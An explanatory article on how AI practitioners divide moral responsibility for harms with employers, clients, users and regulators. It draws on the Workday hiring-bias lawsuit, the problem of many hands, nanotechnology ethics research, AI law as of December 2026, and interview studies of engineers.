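# How AI practitioners divide moral responsibility between themselves and regulators

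## What does it mean to divide moral responsibility for AI?

The division of moral responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated or tacit arrangement about who must address which harms from building and using AI systems, and whom others may blame or praise afterwards. It usually involves four parties: practitioners (anyone whose paid or research work includes building AI systems or robots), the companies that employ them, the customers who buy and use the systems, and regulators (the legislatures, agencies and courts that set or enforce binding rules). Social scientists have studied this arrangement by interviewing, surveying and observing engineers, and philosophers have asked when one party may fairly leave a concern to another.

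### A hiring tool and the people around it

In 2023, job applicant Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California company whose software many large employers use to screen applications. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. His complaint says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. According to the law firm Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Workday replied that it only supplies a tool that applies the criteria employers choose. Workday responded similarly in June 2026, when Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss most of the claims. It said in a statement that its recruiting tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). At that point, no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

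So the vendor points to the employer. The employer can point back, since it bought a product whose maker says it tests rigorously for harm to protected groups. An engineer at the vendor can point to both, because the customer picks the criteria and colleagues on the company's responsible AI programme do the testing. Now suppose the vendor had built its tool on another firm's language model, which is common, though not alleged here. The engineer could then say that the bias came with the model and that nobody expected those using the model to know its inner workings. Software engineers call building from such parts modularity. The model's maker could say that it never designed the model for hiring. The sequence of firms that data, models and tools pass through before reaching users is called the AI supply chain, with earlier firms "upstream" and later ones "downstream".

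Regulators can also decline responsibility. Agencies and courts mostly act when someone complains, and experts cited by Claims Journal suspect that lawsuits over hiring software are rare partly because applicants often do not know an employer used it.

### Duty, blame and liability

Some of these replies are correct answers to different questions rather than evasions, because "responsible" has several meanings that can apply to different people. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure something goes well or to prevent a harm. Backward-looking responsibility is being open to blame or praise for something that has happened. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it can exist without moral blame.

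One claim in the Workday case is that the software can weed out disabled or ill applicants through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. The forward-looking duty to look for that effect falls most naturally on the vendor's engineers, who can run the software on thousands of applications before release. It falls to a lesser degree on employers, who can compare the people who applied with the people they interviewed. Applicants cannot make either check. Blame depends instead on what the engineers and employers each knew or should have found out. Liability depends on the statutes, and US employment law allows some claims over a practice that screens out a protected group more often, even if nobody intended it. An employer could therefore owe damages for a flaw it could not realistically have detected.

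A party can also deserve blame without being legally liable. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the court in San Francisco asked the parties whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that rejects every graduate of historically black colleges. If the employers didn't know, the vendor would deserve all the blame, yet under a narrow reading of the law nobody would be liable. Seyfarth reports that this gap was part of the court's reason, in July 2024, for letting Mobley argue that Workday acted as its customers' "agent", although the court dismissed his claim that the company was an employment agency. In May 2025 the court provisionally let the case proceed on behalf of a wider group of applicants. It found that the software's rankings could amount to a hiring recommendation, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI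 Hiring Suit* (2025). These rulings have moved the law some way towards holding the vendor responsible, but they don't address which engineer should have checked what.

Liability can even work against the forward-looking duty, as an older engineering disaster shows. Doorn (2011), in *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks*, describes the collapse of a Texan television tower commissioned in 1982. One firm, Antenna Engineering, designed the antenna, and another, Riggers, hoisted it section by section. The last section carried microwave baskets that got in the way of the lifting cables. Riggers asked the designers to help with a redesign, then to let it remove the baskets, and finally to review its own improvised fix. Antenna Engineering refused all three requests. It had let a crew remove the baskets on an earlier job and had ended up liable when the crew put them back badly. Commenting on the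 new plan might have made it liable again. The improvised part failed and five people died. Riggers had underestimated the stress on the bolts by a factor of seven, and the bolts were half as strong as they should have been. Only the bolt manufacturer faced a lawsuit, which it settled.

The bolt maker was legally responsible, and Riggers was contractually responsible for the hoisting. Antenna Engineering had broken neither the law nor its contract, but it had the expertise to catch the error, and its fear of liability gave it a reason not to look. Doorn concludes that moral responsibility has to cover more than law and job descriptions assign.

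### The problem of many hands

The tower is also an example of what philosophers call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson formulated it in 1980 for public officials. So many officials shape a policy, at so many levels, that an outsider may find no single person who independently formed it and carried it out. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing. In 1996 she listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability for software. The others were the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

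For safety, deciding who should prevent harm matters more than deciding who is to blame for it, although people usually state the problem in terms of blame. Doorn observes that research and development networks often lack a strict hierarchy or a clear division of tasks. This makes it more likely that something is neglected because each member assumes another will handle it or already has, which can happen even when nobody is careless or cynical.

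One can hold the person at the top responsible, or everybody together, or each individual for a share. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of who makes sure that Swedish hospitals use the results of clinical research, sets out these options and warns that a duty everyone holds collectively may become no one's. With AI, the collective can be very large. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* gives the example of an algorithm whose bias comes from the English language itself, in which case some responsibility might lie with the whole community of English speakers, past and present. Even if this is true, it gives an engineer working on a biased hiring tool very little guidance.

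### Where the idea of a division of moral labour comes from

One way to solve the problem is to assign the moral concerns in advance, as a firm assigns tasks. Scholars call this a division of moral labour, and the phrase entered studies of technology largely through nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Between 2006 and 2009 the European Commission funded DEEPEN, a project on how scientists, companies and the public understood "responsible development" in that field. Arie Rip and Clare Shelley-Egan, who study science and technology, took part. The physicist Richard Jones, who used the phrase in print in 2009, suspected he had picked it up from Rip.

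Shelley-Egan describes a division of moral labour as a division of obligations and commitments that comes with notions of who is eligible for praise or blame. Her definition therefore covers both forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility and does not depend on the law. She also says the division emerges from a struggle between parties with different interests. It may turn out to be fair and productive, but it is not fair or productive just because everybody has settled into it.

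For the project, she and her colleagues interviewed people at companies with some stake in nanotechnology: a chemical company, two semiconductor firms, a food and drink maker, and a conglomerate with a food business. At first the respondents played the technology down, saying that it was a natural next step in what they already did and that acting responsibly was part of their ordinary corporate social responsibility. When the interviewers raised the calls for a ban on nanotechnology development, respondents at all but the semiconductor firms began to describe the technology as revolutionary and as a help against climate change or cancer. One respondent suggested that a moratorium might itself be ethically questionable.

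The respondents' comments about campaign groups are the most relevant to AI practitioners. Several welcomed the groups and thought somebody should ask critical questions on the public's behalf. One called it a very good thing that such groups watch developments closely. Others accused the groups of agitation and of using misleading information. In Shelley-Egan's reading, both reactions rest on the same arrangement, in which developers are free to concentrate on progress while government agencies and campaign groups deal with ethical and social issues. The respondents who welcomed the groups were, in effect, praising them for doing a job that the companies did not regard as their own.

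This evidence is thin in places. It comes from five companies and records how people argued in interviews, sometimes when provoked by a question about a ban, not what the companies did in their laboratories. However, the wider project found the same pattern among researchers. *Reconfiguring Responsibility* (Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues, 2009) summarises the standard view as one in which scientists do the science while society and ethicists deal with the implications. *What does it mean to be a responsible nanoscientist?* (Jones, 2009) describes a variant among academics, in which basic research carries no moral weight until somebody applies it, and the technologists and industrialists who apply it are responsible for the consequences. Together with the interviews, this suggests that academic scientists leave the moral questions to industry, while people in industry leave them to agencies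 and campaigners.

Jones does not think the academics' version is tenable, but he has some sympathy for it. Researchers often cannot foresee what others will do with a discovery and have little influence over it, and he places the primary responsibility for a toxic exposure on whoever exposed people to the hazard. He asks researchers only to reflect on possible consequences, listen to other points of view and give warning. He also worries that codes of conduct aimed at individual scientists distract from the harder work of making institutions responsible.

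Shelley-Egan's own objection is that a solid division of moral labour, one that works because everyone accepts it and carries it out, can become a hindrance when circumstances or values change. New concerns arise that fit nobody's existing role, while everyone keeps to the old ones. The parties then have to loosen the arrangement before they can build another. She saw a sign of this in the collaboration between the chemical manufacturer DuPont and the non-profit group Environmental Defense, which one would have expected to be adversaries.

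### What the law requires in December 2026

AI practitioners can hand a concern to regulators more easily than to anyone else, so it matters which concerns regulators have actually taken on.

The European Union has the most comprehensive law, the AI Act of 2024, and has already postponed a central part of it. Eight of the Act's bans, including those on social scoring and emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025. A ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect this month. Duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software used in hiring among "high-risk" uses, which carry the heaviest obligations short of a ban. Those obligations were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*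 (2026), has moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside certain products already covered by EU safety rules.

The delay arose because the regulator had passed part of the work to standards bodies, and that work was late. The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on technical standards to spell them out. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were to deliver the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed that date and then a second one in August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had come out by then.

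The United States has no comparable federal statute, but several states have passed AI laws. Illinois amended its human rights law in 2024 to cover employers' use of AI in hiring, and California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks. General laws also apply to AI. In the Workday case, Judge Lin held that California's anti-discrimination law can protect applicants who live and seek work outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters.

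In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a "voluntary framework" for government review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers this clause the most important in the order. Writers at Just Security, a law and policy forum, add that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute. Events have cast doubt on whether the framework is voluntary. Also in June, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, and the Brennan Center (2026) thought the ban might be a preview of future regulation. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish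 it. The think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls it voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, also treats the arrangement as de facto licensing and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

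Britain has no dedicated AI law. Practitioners there work under general statutes on matters such as data protection and equality.

### Existing law and expected law

A practitioner who says "that is for the regulators" may mean that existing law has settled the question, or that she is leaving it for a future law to settle. Both positions defer to regulation, but they need different defences.

Deference to existing law has a good deal going for it. Jones notes that a test of lawfulness is clear, and that it ties a researcher's conduct to the will of society through democratic institutions. His reservations are that law is slow to catch up with new technology and that many people would deny that whatever is legal is ethical. Still, a practitioner who defers in this way can check her position. She can read the statute, ask a lawyer whether it covers her product, and find out who enforces it.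 (The answer is likely to be firmer for a product of an established type, or normal design, than for one that departs from it, or radical design.)

Expected law can't be checked in the same way, and it may arrive late, in another form or not at all. It is also easy to confuse with existing law. Suppose an engineer in Europe is building a CV-sorting tool this month and says that the AI Act takes care of bias. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal in the EU, whatever software the employer uses, so on that point she is deferring to existing law. The Act's own high-risk requirements have been enacted, but they do not bind her yet, most of the standards that would tell her how to meet them are still in draft, and the date they start to apply has already moved once. Until December 2027, no authority will check her tool against those requirements, and she, her employer and its customers will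 decide whether anyone tests it in the way the requirements describe.

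## Whom do AI practitioners hold responsible when they are asked?

An engineer in that position can regard the testing as her own job, her employer's, the customer's or the future regulator's. Most practitioners interviewed about responsibility for AI have named several responsible parties, including themselves. How much responsibility they accept varies a good deal, and so does the way the interviewers raised the subject.

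### Twenty-one practitioners in Australia

*Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020) gives the most detailed account. The two sociologists interviewed 21 people who build AI in Australia, seven each from academia, the public sector and private firms. The interviewees' systems included government chatbots, software for monitoring financial brokers, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The interviews averaged 48 minutes and covered the interviewee's own projects before turning to fairness and ethics. Orr and Davis left "ethics" undefined to hear the practitioners' own working idea of it.

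Every interviewee called ethics a critical part of the work. They also knew about scandals such as racial bias in COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American parole decisions, and the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car. They were much less clear about who was responsible for preventing future scandals.

Orr and Davis describe practitioners' answers as a sequence. Legislators, employers and clients set the limits, practitioners turn those limits into working software, and responsibility then passes to users and the machines themselves. Practitioners understand the technology but cannot decide what it is for, and the people who set the limits have that power but often don't understand the technology.

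One public-sector practitioner said that the number one priority for an organisation using data is the question "is this legal?" Whether something is ethical was, by comparison, "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Orr and Davis interpret this as replacing the ethical question with the legal one. The legal question already has a written answer, while the ethical one requires a judgement that the practitioner would have to defend. By concentrating on compliance, the practitioner passes the harder question to legislators.

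Two other interviewees whom Orr and Davis quote on the law fit this reading less well. A private-sector practitioner called the law the very minimum and said that the firm still has to decide whether a lawful project is appropriate. Another said that regulation lets chief executives adopt a moral position without having to defend it to shareholders, which is closer to a hope that the law will help a willing executive do more. Only the public-sector practitioner described legality as crowding out ethics, and that remark was about how organisations usually behave rather than an admission about the practitioner's own conduct.

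Orr and Davis think AI law is often loose, and where it is, employers supply the ethical principles. A researcher building autonomous weapons worked within just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when violence is justified, which the researcher's organisation had adopted. Another interviewee described a "highly, highly ethical" company whose motto drives everything it does, but could not remember what the letters of the motto stood for. Orr and Davis conclude that people cared less about the specific principles than about being confident that the company had some. A principle that an employee can't recall seems unlikely to guide a design decision unless the company has built it into its procedures.

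Clients come next. Orr and Davis count paying customers, senior executives and the funders of academic research as clients. The practitioner who called the law a minimum also said that the firm advises its clients and refuses to do anything illegal, but "ultimately, it's up to the client". Another private-sector practitioner gave the example of executives who don't understand their data scientists' models and ask for more profit or more clicks. The data scientists take that to be the ethical framework they are supposed to work in. Nobody has told them to avoid neo-Nazi sites, so the company may unintentionally end up advertising on one because its visitors click a lot.

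### The share that practitioners keep

Practitioners know more about their systems than the people they work for. This lets them hold the people above them responsible, but it also leaves them with decisions nobody else can make, and leaves clients in charge of a process they cannot check. One academic said there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". A private-sector interviewee said that accountability never comes up in discussions with clients, because the clients know too little about the algorithms to ask.

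Practitioners make some of these decisions under ordinary time pressure. One said they had only an afternoon, not a week, to make a system a bit better. Others worried about how they had used their discretion. The public-sector practitioner who spoke most plainly about relying on legality was also among those most worried about what it leaves out. This interviewee said that teams make trade-offs naively, based on their own experience, without understanding what those trade-offs mean for other people, and thought that designers should bear in mind that a system meant to improve lives may make them worse.

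The interviewees claimed much less control over a system after its release. One expected the market to deal with unethical companies because users would avoid them. Another compared the work to making guns, where the maker supplies the tool and someone else decides whom to shoot. A third imagined a death caused by a fault in a medical system. This person said the developers could show their safety analysis and argue that they had missed the fault because of the system's complexity, not negligence.

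Orr and Davis treat both the gun comparison and the imagined medical case as ways of moving responsibility away from practitioners. But only the gun comparison implies that practitioners have no duty to prevent harm. The medical case implies that developers do have this duty, since their defence is that they did a proper safety analysis, but that they don't deserve blame if the analysis fails.

### Leaving the system to its users

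Other researchers have found that practitioners assign a much larger share of responsibility to users. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies, ranging from a health-care software firm with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. The interviewers mostly avoided the word "ethics" and asked about practical matters, such as whether the company could trace a design decision to the person who made it. When asked directly, all six said that taking ethics into account was useful but that their own development practices did not do so.

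The researchers then compared the respondents' concerns with what they said they had done about them. At all five companies, for example, respondents worried about whether developers could understand how their system worked, but only three had taken clear steps to address this. Five of the six respondents were concerned that their system might cause harm. One reported designing their system so that even a wrong output would do no damage, another relied mainly on keeping to contracts and managing projects responsibly, and a third named no measure.

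The respondents thought users were responsible for staying safe, whatever precautions the developers had taken. They thought a doctor or a factory worker, for example, should treat the system's suggestions critically. Yet they also thought users would gain nothing from technical details. One, whose software advises operators in paper plants, said the operators don't know what happens inside it and don't need to. Another admitted to not having really spoken to the end users. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that these views fit together badly, because they require users to judge a system that the developers see no reason to explain.

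The respondents also thought of harm mainly as physical injury. Some said their product, such as a business intelligence tool, could do no direct harm because it was purely digital. On that view, the hiring software in the Workday case would hardly count as risky, because it does not physically injure anyone. This affects how they divide responsibility, because people must recognise a harm before they hold anyone responsible for it.

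The developer at the health-care firm said that the rules on its product were so strict that the firm had ethics covered, and that "we consequently think about these things [ethics] even less". Vakkuri and colleagues cite this interview as evidence that regulation makes developers take ethical issues into account and raises their awareness of them. The quotation supports the first point but contradicts the second. However, this developer also expressed the strongest sense of personal responsibility for users' well-being of any respondent, which suggests that they still cared about patients despite thinking less about ethics.

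### Developers of health-care prediction tools

A larger set of interviews shows what happens when developers and a regulator each expect the other to take responsibility. For *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 people at 15 US organisations between July 2019 and July 2020. The interviewees ranged from data scientists to executives and were building software to predict, for example, which people will fall ill, return to hospital or cost a lot to treat.

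At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was proposing to assess how companies develop medical software, rather than the finished products. Under the existing approach, an algorithm that keeps updating would need new approval after each update. The change would shift more of the work of finding and reducing harms to developers. It covered only software that legally counts as a medical device, which was a relatively small part of what these interviewees were building.

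Such a plan depends on developers accepting the responsibility. The research team asked them about benefits, harms and regulation, but never directly about whether they accepted it. The team then searched the transcripts for remarks that showed where the developers thought responsibility lay. This probably reduced the pressure to give a respectable answer, but developers who made no such remark may have been silent only because the subject didn't come up.

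An earlier article from the same interviews, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022), in *Not in my AI*, sorts the remarks that kept responsibility at a distance into eight kinds. Four of them play down the risk:

- Health data are no more sensitive than financial data.
- Doctors who decide by gut feeling are scarier than computers.
- The benefits justify the dangers.
- Bias is a problem for other types of AI, but not for the speaker's.

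The other four leave the risk standing and assign it to someone else:

- The clinician makes the final decision. (One developer compared the software to a cartoon dog that points at something and leaves the clinician to go and look.)
- Any harm comes from how customers use the product.
- The speaker lacks the expertise, or has a different role.
- Regulation prevents the harm.

One team that relied on regulation had noticed a possible harm and discussed it with the company, then went ahead because "there's federal laws in place to prevent that from happening". That would be a good reason if the laws covered the case and somebody enforced them, but the interviews as a whole give grounds for doubt. Nichol and colleagues found that developers were not very aware of the laws that applied to their products, and that those who relied on regulation to deal with harm sometimes knew little about the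 relevant policies. At least one developer doubted that regulation could work for products that keep changing. Meanwhile, the FDA was planning to rely more on developers.

Other interviewees were specific about the responsibility they accepted. One worked with software that assesses insurance claims. A developer can tune such a tool to catch more of the valid claims while also paying some invalid ones, or the reverse. This developer said that clients rarely understand the setting, which gives the data scientist "tremendous powers", and preferred that people have their claims paid. Another said that if a tool wrongly flags a patient for a gruelling treatment, some of the blame "does lay on our shoulders". A third reported persuading a separate analytics team not to build predictions around cost. Such predictions can lead to biased results for groups that already receive less care. Few of the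 developers who recognised a moral problem described doing anything about it.

Nichol and colleagues report almost no overlap between the participants who distanced themselves from responsibility and those who took it, which suggests two camps, but their quotations make the camps look less separate. The participant who cited federal law also said they would probably not work for the company if its products didn't benefit patients. The one who dismissed concerns about the privacy of health data was uneasy about what companies do with such tools. A participant who found gut decisions scarier than a computer's had accepted lower performance from a model so that others could inspect it. The categories seem to describe individual remarks better than they describe people. The researchers also looked for a trait of the developers or their employers that was associated with a better grasp of harms,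 but found none.

### Responsibility after release

In the Australian interviews, practitioners held users and machines responsible once a product was released. *Tech workers’ perspectives on ethical issues in AI development*, however, reports that staff of a major AI company, interviewed in 2020 and 2021, were particularly worried about "legacy systems", older software still in use that had become hard to monitor and maintain and that got in the way of building more ethical products. A companion analysis of interviews at one multinational in the same years found that teams and products changed too often for a fixed assignment of responsibility to stay accurate, and that the company had trouble motivating engineers to do routine maintenance.

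Maintenance comes after release, and mostly only the company can do it. A practitioner who says that an AI system develops a life of its own may be accurately describing software that behaves unpredictably, but may also be describing a product that nobody has the time or incentive to maintain.

The company's staff also had no common understanding of the word "bias", which has a technical meaning in statistics as well as an everyday one. Two engineers who agree to take responsibility for bias may therefore work on different problems.

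### How common is each view?

Interviews are good for finding out which views practitioners hold. If one in ten practitioners held a view, there would be about an 89% chance that 21 randomly chosen interviewees included at least one of them. Interviews are much worse for estimating how common a view is, because the interviewees are volunteers and rarely all answer the same question.

The health-care interviews show how wide the uncertainty can be. In a later, fuller analysis, 70% of the 40 participants made at least one remark that counted as morally engaged, although most of these remarks showed only that the speaker was aware of a moral issue. The team had approached 76 people, and 36 did not take part. If none of those 36 would have made such a remark, the figure for all 76 would be 37%. If all of them would have, it would be 84%. Nichol and colleagues warn that they did not design the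 study to measure frequency.

Biedma Nunez's bachelor's thesis, *Who Cares About Fairness* (2022), comes closest to asking practitioners directly whom they hold responsible. He interviewed 30 people, including students, in 16 countries and asked who should be accountable for fairness in machine learning. He cites three who said developers and four who named companies, executives, product owners or others besides themselves. One data scientist said, "Fairness is my own responsibility," while a developer in financial technology thought top executives should be accountable. Seven answers are too few to show how common each view is. He also found participants with North American ties more willing than Europeans to support legal action over discriminatory AI, but he interviewed only eight people from North American countries and 13 from European ones, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

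An unusual strength of the thesis, however, is that Biedma Nunez could see some of what participants did as well as hear what they thought, because he asked them to work through a set of medical data. When he presented the task to one developer, the developer cited the employer's procedure, saying "By regulation, this should be dropped". He calls such behaviour cynical, which seems harsh on someone following a rule. But the reply is a rare example of a developer deferring to existing law during a technical task, even if the task was an exercise.

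### A comparison with nanoscientists

*Scientists’ Ethical Obligations and Social Responsibility for Nanotechnology Research* (Corley, Kim and Scheufele, 2015) reports a survey that 444 leading US nanoscientists answered by post in 2011. Few rules then dealt specifically with nanomaterials in the workplace, although a general law of 1970 required US employers to keep workplaces free of known dangers. The respondents all rated the same eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

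| Statement (partly paraphrased) | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Heads of industrial laboratories have an ethical duty to protect their workers from nanomaterials | 4.72 |
| Heads of university laboratories have the same duty | 4.67 |
| Scientists should be free to do the research they want if they respect ethical standards | 4.24 |
| A discovery is neither good nor bad in itself, and only its use matters | 4.18 |
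| Federal funding agencies should require laboratories to have internal guidelines that protect workers | 4.07 |
| The authorities should formally oblige scientists to respect ethical standards | 3.80 |
| As members of society, scientists share in the responsibility for any use or misuse of their discoveries | 3.11 |
| Scientists are responsible for other people's misuse of their discoveries | 1.85 |

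The two statements at the bottom, both about scientists' responsibility for what happens to their discoveries, are the most useful for interpreting surveys of AI researchers. Most respondents must have rejected the idea that scientists "are responsible" for misuse by others, yet opinion on whether they "share responsibility" was near the middle of the scale. The gap of 1.26 points is far too large to be an accident of sampling. The statements differ by more than one word, since the second also covers good uses and appeals to scientists as members of society. Still, a survey could find that scientists accept responsibility or that they refuse it, depending on which statement it used. Answers to the milder statement also varied the most of the eight, so its average probably reflects real disagreement rather than general indifference.

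The respondents agreed most strongly about harms inside the laboratory, where the person in charge controls the exposure. They placed responsibility further from the laboratory as the uses moved further from it. The DEEPEN researchers found the same view among academic nanoscientists, who thought basic research had no moral significance until somebody applied it. Similarly, practitioners in the Australian AI interviews felt responsible for their technical choices but much less so for what users did later.

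These scientists did not deny the duty to protect workers, even though specific rules were scarce, and they leaned towards having both funders and the authorities impose requirements. When asked at what level nanotechnology regulation should operate, 55% chose national, 32% international and 10% local or state. The question did not offer "no regulation" as an answer, so these figures don't show how many wanted regulation.

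These results apply only loosely to AI. About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities, and Corley and colleagues found that the sense of responsibility varied with where people worked. On average, respondents also rated nanotechnology as very useful to society (4.77) and not especially risky (2.42). They may have accepted responsibility more readily because they didn't expect it to demand much of them.

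### How far to trust the answers

These findings all come from people who agreed to talk, and Orr and Davis expect that those who refused would have given a different picture. The most likely bias is that people who already think about ethics are more willing to spend an hour discussing it, in which case the interviews overstate how much responsibility practitioners accept. Paying participants, as with the $100 gift card the health-care developers received, may reduce this bias but can't remove it. Many of the Australian interviewees also feared professional repercussions and would not discuss particular systems in detail, so the interviews may leave out the cases in which responsibility was most contested.

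People also tend to give answers that reflect well on them, and they can easily tell a researcher that ethics matters without acting on it. All six respondents in Vakkuri and colleagues' study said that ethics mattered but that their development practices took no account of it, which is a good reason to ask about practice separately. Even then, the researchers were relying on the respondents' descriptions of what they did.

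A randomised experiment suggests that such answers can shift easily. In *‘It wasn’t me’*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) told 263 programmers in the United States either that people direct technology and are responsible for it, or that technology evolves in ways people cannot influence. Those told that people direct technology expressed a stronger intention to correct bias in AI. The effect appeared among programmers who were relatively comfortable with inequality between social groups, while those who favoured equality expressed strong intentions in either case. An interviewer's introduction could influence answers in the same way. The experiment measured only stated intentions, not whether the programmers went on to correct biased systems.

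Orr and Davis left "ethics" undefined, which let them find out what practitioners had in mind, but one interviewee may have been talking about privacy and another about weapons. A respondent in Vakkuri and colleagues' study avoided the word at work because, in the respondent's view, everyone understands it differently and can decide that it has nothing to do with them. *It's about power* (2023) argues that research on single principles such as fairness narrows what engineers can raise, and instead collects the concerns that 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees named for themselves. That method is better for learning what worries engineers than for comparing how they would divide responsibility for the same harm.

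Most of these interviews also predate the wide use of general-purpose language models. The Australian, health-care and multinational interviews all took place by 2021. In 2019 the health-care developer in Vakkuri and colleagues' study said that the debate about AI ethics hardly concerned anyone except perhaps Google, because AI "really isn't at the level" where it would need such thought. Few practitioners would say so now. The interviewees typically built a particular system for a known purpose, and the other parties they named were mostly their employers, clients and users. A practitioner who adapts another company's model today can also name the model's maker, and knows less about what is inside the product. The law has changed too, especially in Europe, so a practitioner who talked in 2019 about leaving something to regulators may have been referring to rules that did not yet exist.

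### What later interviews have repeated

The best-supported finding is that developers hand part of the responsibility to the people who use their systems. Vakkuri and colleagues reported this from six interviews. Nichol and colleagues, working separately and asking different questions, then found US developers naming the clinician as the safeguard against harm to patients. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found more broadly that the 27 AI engineers they studied often considered the questions in responsible-AI guidelines to be outside their responsibility or their power to address.

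Practitioners have also repeatedly reported feeling constrained by other people, most recently in interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) summarises the result as "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers could name the risks and described safeguards they wanted to add, but felt unable to implement them. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, says that engineers who raise concerns suffer professionally and that their employers do not reward the work that ethics requires.

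Unlike someone who says "that is not my job", an engineer who makes this complaint accepts the duty and reports an obstacle. But this answer also shows the engineer in the best light, and interviews with engineers alone cannot show how hard they tried or whether their managers would agree with their account. The researchers plan a larger survey to test their findings. Even in medicine, developers' views are far less well known than those of clinicians, patients and health-system leaders, according to Fantus, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*.

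Other studies give less support to the claim that developers think of harm mainly as physical injury. The 40 health-care developers mentioned privacy, racial bias, doctors losing their skills and money wasted on useless tools. The engineers in the Manchester interviews readily identified unfair automated decisions and systems that nobody can explain. The original finding is a poor guide to what practitioners think today, because it was based on six people and awareness may have grown since 2019.

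There is less evidence on whether asking "is it legal?" replaces asking "is it ethical?". One of the Australian practitioners described this happening. In Biedma Nunez's interviews, the developer who cited regulation said that data scientists at the same company consider legal consequences rather than what they personally think is right. The US team that relied on federal law asked the ethical question first, then used the law to settle it. Only three people made these remarks, and none of the researchers compared how the same practitioners behave with and without a law in place.

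## Why do engineers come to see harm as someone else's job?

One explanation starts with modularity, which has been standard practice in software engineering since the 1970s. A programmer who adds a map to a delivery app needs to know what to send the map module and what it will return, but very little about how it works inside. This lets hundreds of people work on one program, and a team can rewrite its part without disturbing the others.

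This arrangement scatters the knowledge needed to foresee harm. To predict that a hiring tool will mark down applicants who took time off for illness, someone has to know how the model scores gaps in a CV, what data it learned from, where the employer sets the cut-off and who applies. A different team or firm may hold each of those facts. Widder and Nafus argue that the sense of responsibility is divided in the same way, which is how their 27 interviewees could acknowledge that AI does harm and still leave the problem to someone outside their own team. The researchers treat modularity as a set of beliefs about good work as well as a technique. Under those beliefs, an engineer who worries about what happens outside her module is spending time on something a good design would let her ignore.

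### One system from three positions

Widder and Nafus give the example of a camera system that detects people at the edge of a power plant. It may begin as a published academic method, which programmers turn into a free, pretrained model. Another firm then retrains that model to work with the plant's own cameras and computers. Three of the interviewees worked at roughly these stages, but on unrelated products.

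The academic researcher had devised a general procedure for improving machine-learning models, and called its possible applications "potentially endless". Asked whether any use would concern him, he could think only of the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Because he had no particular use in mind, he wasn't thinking of any particular harm. The interviewers object, correctly, that a procedure that improves every model also improves the harmful ones. But this doesn't settle what he should do, since withholding the procedure would also prevent its harmless uses.

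An engineer in the middle of the chain had assembled a translation demo from open-source components to show off speed and accuracy, and he thought few people would care what the translations meant. He knew they could be biased, but he expected any engineer who reused his work to know that too, and he thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He also declined full responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had built it.

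Ignorance alone can't explain this engineer's attitude. He knew about the harm and still saw no reason why he, rather than the next engineer, should do something about it. The next engineer might reasonably assume that, because the demonstration carried a company's logo, the company had already checked it.

The third interviewee was a technical lead at a company making virtual-reality services for defence clients. He worked closest to the users and accepted the most responsibility. He worried about security flaws, and his company vetted its customers. Yet programme managers stood between him and those customers, and his ignorance was partly a choice. He was glad of the separation because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. The company was changing its process to keep him out of customer conversations altogether. An engineer there who objected to the software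 being used to train military drone pilots might never learn much about that use.

### Why control seems to grow as uses narrow

The interviewees believed, with good reason, that they had more control over the effects of their work the closer they were to a specific use. A developer building for one use can imagine who might get hurt, refuse or warn a particular customer, and add a safeguard without making the software worse for thousands of other uses. The inventor of a general method can do none of these things once the method is public.

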